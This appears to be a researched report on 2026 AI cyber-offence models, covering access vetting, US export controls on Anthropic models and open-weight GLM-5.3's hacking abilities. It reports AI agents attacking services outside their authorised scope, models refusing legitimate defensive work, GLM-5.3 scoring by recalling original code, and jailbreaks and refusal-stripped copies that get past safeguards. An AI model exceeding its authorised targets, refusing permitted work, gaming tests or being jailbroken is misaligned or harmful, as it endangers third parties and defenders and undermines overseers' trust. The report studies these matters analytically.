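Even with these limits, the result is a strong reason to vet the model's users. The whole run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploited flaw, and a well-funded criminal group could afford that. GPT-5.6 Sol had exploited only 166 flaws with the same system. In ExploitGym, which used a different set of known flaws, Mythos Preview had exploited only three kernel flaws with the defences on.

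OpenAI's other results are also impressive, but OpenAI measured most of them itself. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high in severity. It scored 48.5% on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also completed 95% of the tasks in a newer test of attacks over a network. Astra refused all of those tasks, even with Daybreak Blue access, so the test can't show which model is more skilled.

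Vetting the customer doesn't prevent the model from attacking something the customer never chose, as OpenAI's own agents did at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that a researcher sets. In OpenAI's tests, the model exploited services outside those limits in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It never did so when it also had the safety instructions that OpenAI uses for customers. The 0.07% rate would still matter if thousands of customers each ran the model many times without those instructions.

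OpenAI also sets technical limits on access to the model. By default, customers' software can reach it only from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a thief with stolen login details would also have to get into one of those networks. OpenAI compares what the model does with what the customer is authorised to do. It also limits requests that could severely harm essential services, and it adjusted those limits after Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's models in a mock power plant. In that test, GPT-6 Cyber found two unknown flaws in software used to manage the devices that cut off power when a fault occurs.

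### What defenders complain about

Refusals are the most common complaint. Axios reported that by August, many defenders were frequently getting refusals from several companies' leading models. The problem is worst during an attack, when a team may have to study the intruder's code immediately and can't wait for a company to approve an application for access. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when Anthropic's models refused to help it.

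OpenAI accepts much of the criticism. It said at Astra's launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and promised to adjust them. It had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because the previous cyber model kept refusing researchers' requests. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, says in OpenAI's announcement that fewer refusals help authorised researchers keep their momentum. He was an early customer whom OpenAI chose to quote, so his praise is weak evidence of the typical user's experience.

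Max Justicz, a robotics executive who looks for flaws as a hobby, objects that OpenAI seems to have "nerfed" (deliberately weakened) Daybreak Blue. His own case, described in Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, also supports the opposite worry, that the limits are too loose. Justicz joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, then gave GPT-5.6 Sol some code in which he had once found a flaw and asked for others at least as bad. Two hours later he had one that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He reported it, and the maintainers released a patch.

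A photo of a driving licence shows who someone claims to be, but almost nothing about what they intend. Justicz was honest, and recording customers' identities might deter some people who aren't. But his result shows how much a customer can do in the lower tier, even though the model there completes only 2% of OpenAI's advanced requests. Refusing to write exploits does little to stop someone from finding flaws, and some flaws take hardly any further work to exploit.

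Defenders also say that the checks put them at a disadvantage because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. This argument is stronger for advanced research, which developers restrict most, than for ordinary code review, which anyone can do with a public model. OpenAI says it wants to expand Daybreak "dramatically" to small organisations, independent researchers and maintainers. In November it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red members and promised them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. It has also announced a $1 billion programme that includes subsidised access for government agencies and essential services with little money.

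Fernholz says new models have given defenders more work than they can handle. Justicz spent about $5,000 of his own money on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits. Easier access alone wouldn't help a volunteer who can't afford the searches or has no time to deal with the results.

Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days by default, and its verification programme normally requires that staff be able to review conversations flagged by automatic checks. It needs these records to judge customers by their history. But security researchers may send details of unrepaired flaws, sometimes in a client's software, which would make the stored conversations extremely valuable to a thief.

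Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automatic checks on records kept in the customer's own cloud storage. It wasn't yet generally available when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Until it is, organisations that already have an exemption from data storage can keep that exemption, but others have to accept 30 days of storage. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't join the programme without an exemption, because Bedrock doesn't support the human reviews. OpenAI lets Daybreak customers opt out of having its models trained on their use, according to The Vanguard USA. That addresses a different concern, since a company can monitor and store conversations without training on them.

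### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before it could export the models or give any foreign national access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented because it applied export controls both to AI models and to the mere use of them.

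Export controls usually cover goods or technical knowledge that leave the country. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The order therefore applied to customers abroad, foreign customers in America and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). It switched both models off for everyone, including the Americans the order would have allowed to keep using them. Its other models stayed available.

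The government cited national security, saying it believed someone had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave no details. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the jailbreak worked on many kinds of request or only a few, or whether it gave attackers anything that other public models didn't.

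A serious jailbreak would have been reasonable cause for concern, because only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous. But a rule based on nationality was poorly suited to that danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, while a foreign bank trying to secure its own software lost access. The department may have chosen export law because it allowed immediate action. No law described in these reports gave the department a general power to stop an unsafe release.

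Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A letter without technical details doesn't meet that standard. The government could have given Anthropic the details in private if it was worried that publishing them would spread a working jailbreak.

While Anthropic's models were off, OpenAI released a more permissive version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The government affected both companies' releases in the same month, but only Anthropic faced a formal order.

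The Commerce Department first let Anthropic give some trusted partners access, then withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days of controls. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, in which he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either family of models, including for deemed exports. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime. Those safeguards fit the government's account of a jailbreak, but they don't show how dangerous the jailbreak was.

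Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with stricter safeguards that also affected ordinary programmers. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now go to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came back more slowly, at first only for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

The US government still helps decide who gets Anthropic's least restricted models, even though no export licence is needed. Anthropic reviews every new application for Specialized Access with US officials, and says it is working with them to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. An electricity company outside the United States that wants to test its own grid with Claude at this level must therefore satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't say who decides when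 it and the government disagree.

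## What restriction achieves once open models catch up

Anyone who can't get Anthropic's highest level of access, whether an electricity company or a criminal, can download an open-weight model instead. Since late August 2026, the best open-weight model has roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April, on at least one test of exploiting browser flaws. How much harm a developer prevents by restricting its own model therefore depends on what else attackers can get.

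### The counterfactual question

A developer that wants to know what it achieves by withholding a model has to compare two futures:

*attacks prevented = attacks if it releases the model − attacks if it withholds the model*

Withholding a model doesn't prevent every attack it could be used for, because attackers would use other tools. If criminals break into 100 companies a year with existing tools and would break into 250 with the new model, withholding it prevents 150 break-ins. If another developer publishes a model a year later that lets the same criminals break into 240, withholding the first model then prevents only ten, even though the number of break-ins that happen without it has more than doubled.

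The total risk from such models can therefore be high while the risk added by one more release is low. A developer who says its release changes little and a critic who says these models are dangerous can both be right. The calculation also leaves out defenders, who could have used the withheld model to repair their software. Once withholding it prevents only ten break-ins, the repairs defenders miss could easily matter more.

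Restricting a model also hinders attackers more in some tasks than in others. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. Withholding Mythos probably did more to keep attackers from building exploits, where public models were much further behind, than to keep them from finding flaws.

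Users switch when a model disappears. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the American order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the suspension as an opening for Chinese rivals.

### How far open models lag

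In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI paired each open model with a closed model that had done about as well on its tests, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older.

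AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has only a few network ranges. A model that stalls halfway may lack hacking skill or just be bad at keeping to a long plan. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were much cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

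The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, got a similar result with different tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on cloud servers and combined the results of several benchmarks into one score, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points more than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

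Axios reported in June that GLM-5.2 rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent. But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, it earned 21.4% of the available credit, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

An average lag doesn't show when open models will gain a particular ability. AISI warned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early sign that they might not. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 but never managed to run its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. However, Kimi K3 did take over the whole of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

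DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* treats the zero as a sign that open models may be less of a threat than people fear. Within weeks, Z.ai's next model made that interpretation look too optimistic.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and sold access to it, but held back the weights, the parameters that people need to run the model themselves. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that only selected partners and verified users could use the model's most sensitive functions in the meantime. The weights appeared on 28 August.

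Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The improvement can't have been a complete surprise, because Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model better at finding flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

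GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from about two months of further training. An open-weight model that seems safe enough in tests before release could therefore become more dangerous if someone else with the computing power and skill trains it further.

The two-week delay was long enough for safety tests but not for many repairs. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still holding back the larger model's.

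GLM-5.3's licence places few limits on users, and criminals would ignore any licence. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that only organisations with an annual turnover above $10 billion that want to sell the model as a service need a security review.

### Four tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived" without meaningful safeguards. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make an open rival look dangerous, because it sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's and was preparing to go public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

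Three other organisations have tested the model, including Z.ai itself.

| Tester | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% of the credit on ExploitBench | 78.0% for Fable 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic | Working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |
| CAISI | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far | About four months behind the American frontier |
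| Irregular | 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra in a similar test |

The results look contradictory mainly because the testers compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used its own model from April, while Z.ai used the strongest models on sale in August. CAISI's four-month estimate fits Anthropic's, since four months before GLM-5.3's launch was mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. CAISI's comparison included American models available only to vetted users (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

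Z.ai's own score of 54.4% also supports Anthropic, since it is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai and CAISI used somewhat different scoring. Baptista and Chen reported that nobody had independently verified the scores Z.ai gave at launch.

A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance. But both figures count attempts, and each model may have exploited the same few flaws many times. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6. These numbers are too small to rank the two, though several other open models scored zero.

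Other results suggest that GLM-5.3 is somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3, given two hours per flaw on ExploitGym, succeeded on 105 of 869 flaws, or 12%. In May, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17% of a slightly larger set. The comparison is rough because Z.ai adjusted the time limit for each model's speed.

Irregular's test is the most independent of the company reports, and its results are more modest. GLM-5.3 completed three attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that Kimi K3 had completed one in August and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 of its scenarios. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes, however, that the tests for different models weren't identical.

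Irregular also found that recall of existing code can make some scores for finding flaws unreliable. In one test, it planted flaws in open-source code, and GLM-5.3 could sometimes recall the original. Recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that can recall the original can detect the change without identifying why it is dangerous, but this doesn't help it find flaws that were already in the original. Irregular saw closed models use recalled code too.

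### New flaws and a $20 exploit

GLM-5.3 could not have memorized the flaws that Anthropic's researchers used it to find in current software. In one session, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The model worked for about a day and needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The team reported these flaws to the maintainer. It also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in software for network devices.

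In another test, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recent Chrome flaw and one other known flaw. After eight hours, the model had combined the two flaws into a working exploit chain. The work cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices and took 20 minutes of the researcher's time.

Carlini and colleagues, testing Mythos Preview in April, had spent up to $2,000 on each of the two Linux exploits they described in detail. The targets were different, so comparing the prices doesn't show how fast costs are falling. One success also doesn't show how often such attempts fail. And 20 minutes of help from a specialist who knows which flaws can be combined is worth much more than the same time from a beginner. Still, at this price an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

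### Safeguards that don't last

GLM-5.3 refuses openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's researchers bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests, depending on which simple technique they used. They also produced an altered copy that almost never refused and kept most of its general abilities. Several other developers published altered copies within days. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, though Anthropic ran that comparison itself.

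A user may not even have to bypass a model's safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with a stated malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-development tasks.

The practical barrier to running an open model is hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the minimum memory as 217 GB, far more than an ordinary home computer has. That will stop some beginners, but a criminal group with money can rent servers, as CAISI did for its tests.

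Nobody can recall an open model's weights once people have copied them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June, but Z.ai can't do the same with GLM-5.3, and acknowledged before the release that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 has shown about 410,000 downloads in one month. AISI points out that open release also permanently removes the developer's ability to watch for misuse, ban users or improve safeguards after finding a weakness.

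### A head start of 143 days

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days later, on 28 August. Withholding the model accounts for only the first 63 days of that gap. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and for the remaining 80 days that model's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos-class hacking.

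Whether 143 days was long enough depends on how quickly people fixed each flaw. The table shows the last day someone could report a flaw to its maintainers and still have a company protected by 28 August. It uses the two-week average for patching serious flaws, the usual 90-day disclosure limit, and installation times of seven and 40 days.

| Days to write the patch | Days to install it | Total | Last useful day for the report |
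|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 21 | 7 August |
| 14 | 40 | 54 | 5 July |
| 90 | 7 | 97 | 23 May |
| 90 | 40 | 130 | 20 April |

A company could benefit from almost the whole head start if maintainers wrote patches in two weeks and it installed them within another week. If maintainers used all 90 days and the company took 40 more, only flaws reported in the first 13 days were patched before the head start ended. Many phones could not be patched in time, since Linux patches had taken a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones.

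Most of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects still had no known patch in November, so companies that searched and repaired their own code benefited most from the head start.

The calculation is approximate. Many Glasswing partners had the model for several weeks before 7 April, so their head start was longer. Attackers also needed time to learn how to use GLM-5.3. But attackers already had weaker models, and anyone who got past Fable's safeguards in June wouldn't have had to wait until August.

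### The argument over publishing the weights

On 17 August, while Z.ai was holding back the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI also competes with Z.ai, so his warning deserves the same caution as Anthropic's. But it is plausible, because a criminal with a private copy faces no filters or risk of a ban.

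Saxe makes a similar argument about an even weaker model in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that no single task holds criminals back, so they gain most from an agent that helps with all of them, from breaking into a network to spreading through it. On this view, a moderately skilled open model could do more damage than a highly capable one that criminals can't use.

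The case for publishing the weights is strongest for small defenders. A volunteer maintainer or a hospital's security team can use an open model without applying to anyone, and a foreign government can't cut them off. They can run it on their own machines, so details of an unrepaired flaw never reach an AI company's records. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open model, in July when American models refused to help.

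Z.ai presents its release in these terms, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield", and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the company claims to have found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects but had made only 53 public when it announced the model. Z.ai was keeping most of the rest secret while it notified the projects.

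Open release also helps attackers sooner than defenders, who still have to repair each flaw and wait for users to update. This is a good argument for delaying the publication of strong models' weights, ideally for long enough to make repairs. But every developer with a comparable model would have to wait, because a single early release would end the defenders' head start.

### Who restriction helps now

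Fasano and colleagues conclude that restriction worked, because Glasswing's partners could search their software before attackers had similar models. But Anthropic hasn't said how many of the flaws the partners found were fixed, and nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened if Mythos Preview had gone on sale in April.

The opposite conclusion is that restriction now mostly handicaps defenders, who have to deal with refusals and identity checks while attackers use altered open models. According to an article in Lawfare, keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", and governments should put more effort into securing their own systems and those of companies. The article predicts that everyone will be able to run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desk. GLM-5.3 isn't that model yet, because it needs too much hardware and has lower exploit scores than Mythos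 5.

The handicap is also smaller than it first appears, because defenders can download the same open models as attackers. A team that Anthropic turns down can still use GLM-5.3, but it lacks the advantage over attackers that vetted access to a stronger closed model can provide. The complaint is strongest where a company's rules or customers forbid Chinese models, or where a team can't afford the servers to run an open model.

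Both conclusions can be right about different abilities. Refusing to build the kind of exploit that GLM-5.3 can already build achieves little against a capable criminal group, though it may still stop people who would never set up a server. Restricting the most advanced skills of Astra or GPT-6 Cyber achieves more, because as of late October nobody had shown that an open model could match them.

That advantage will probably be short too. Astra went on sale in September 2026, so an open equivalent would arrive in about January 2027 if the lag is four months, or about April if it is seven. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change. Four months is about 120 days, less than the 130 days a slow company needs if maintainers use the full 90-day limit. Under the 30-day limit that Anthropic is introducing for serious flaws, the same company would need 70 days, if maintainers can meet that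 limit.
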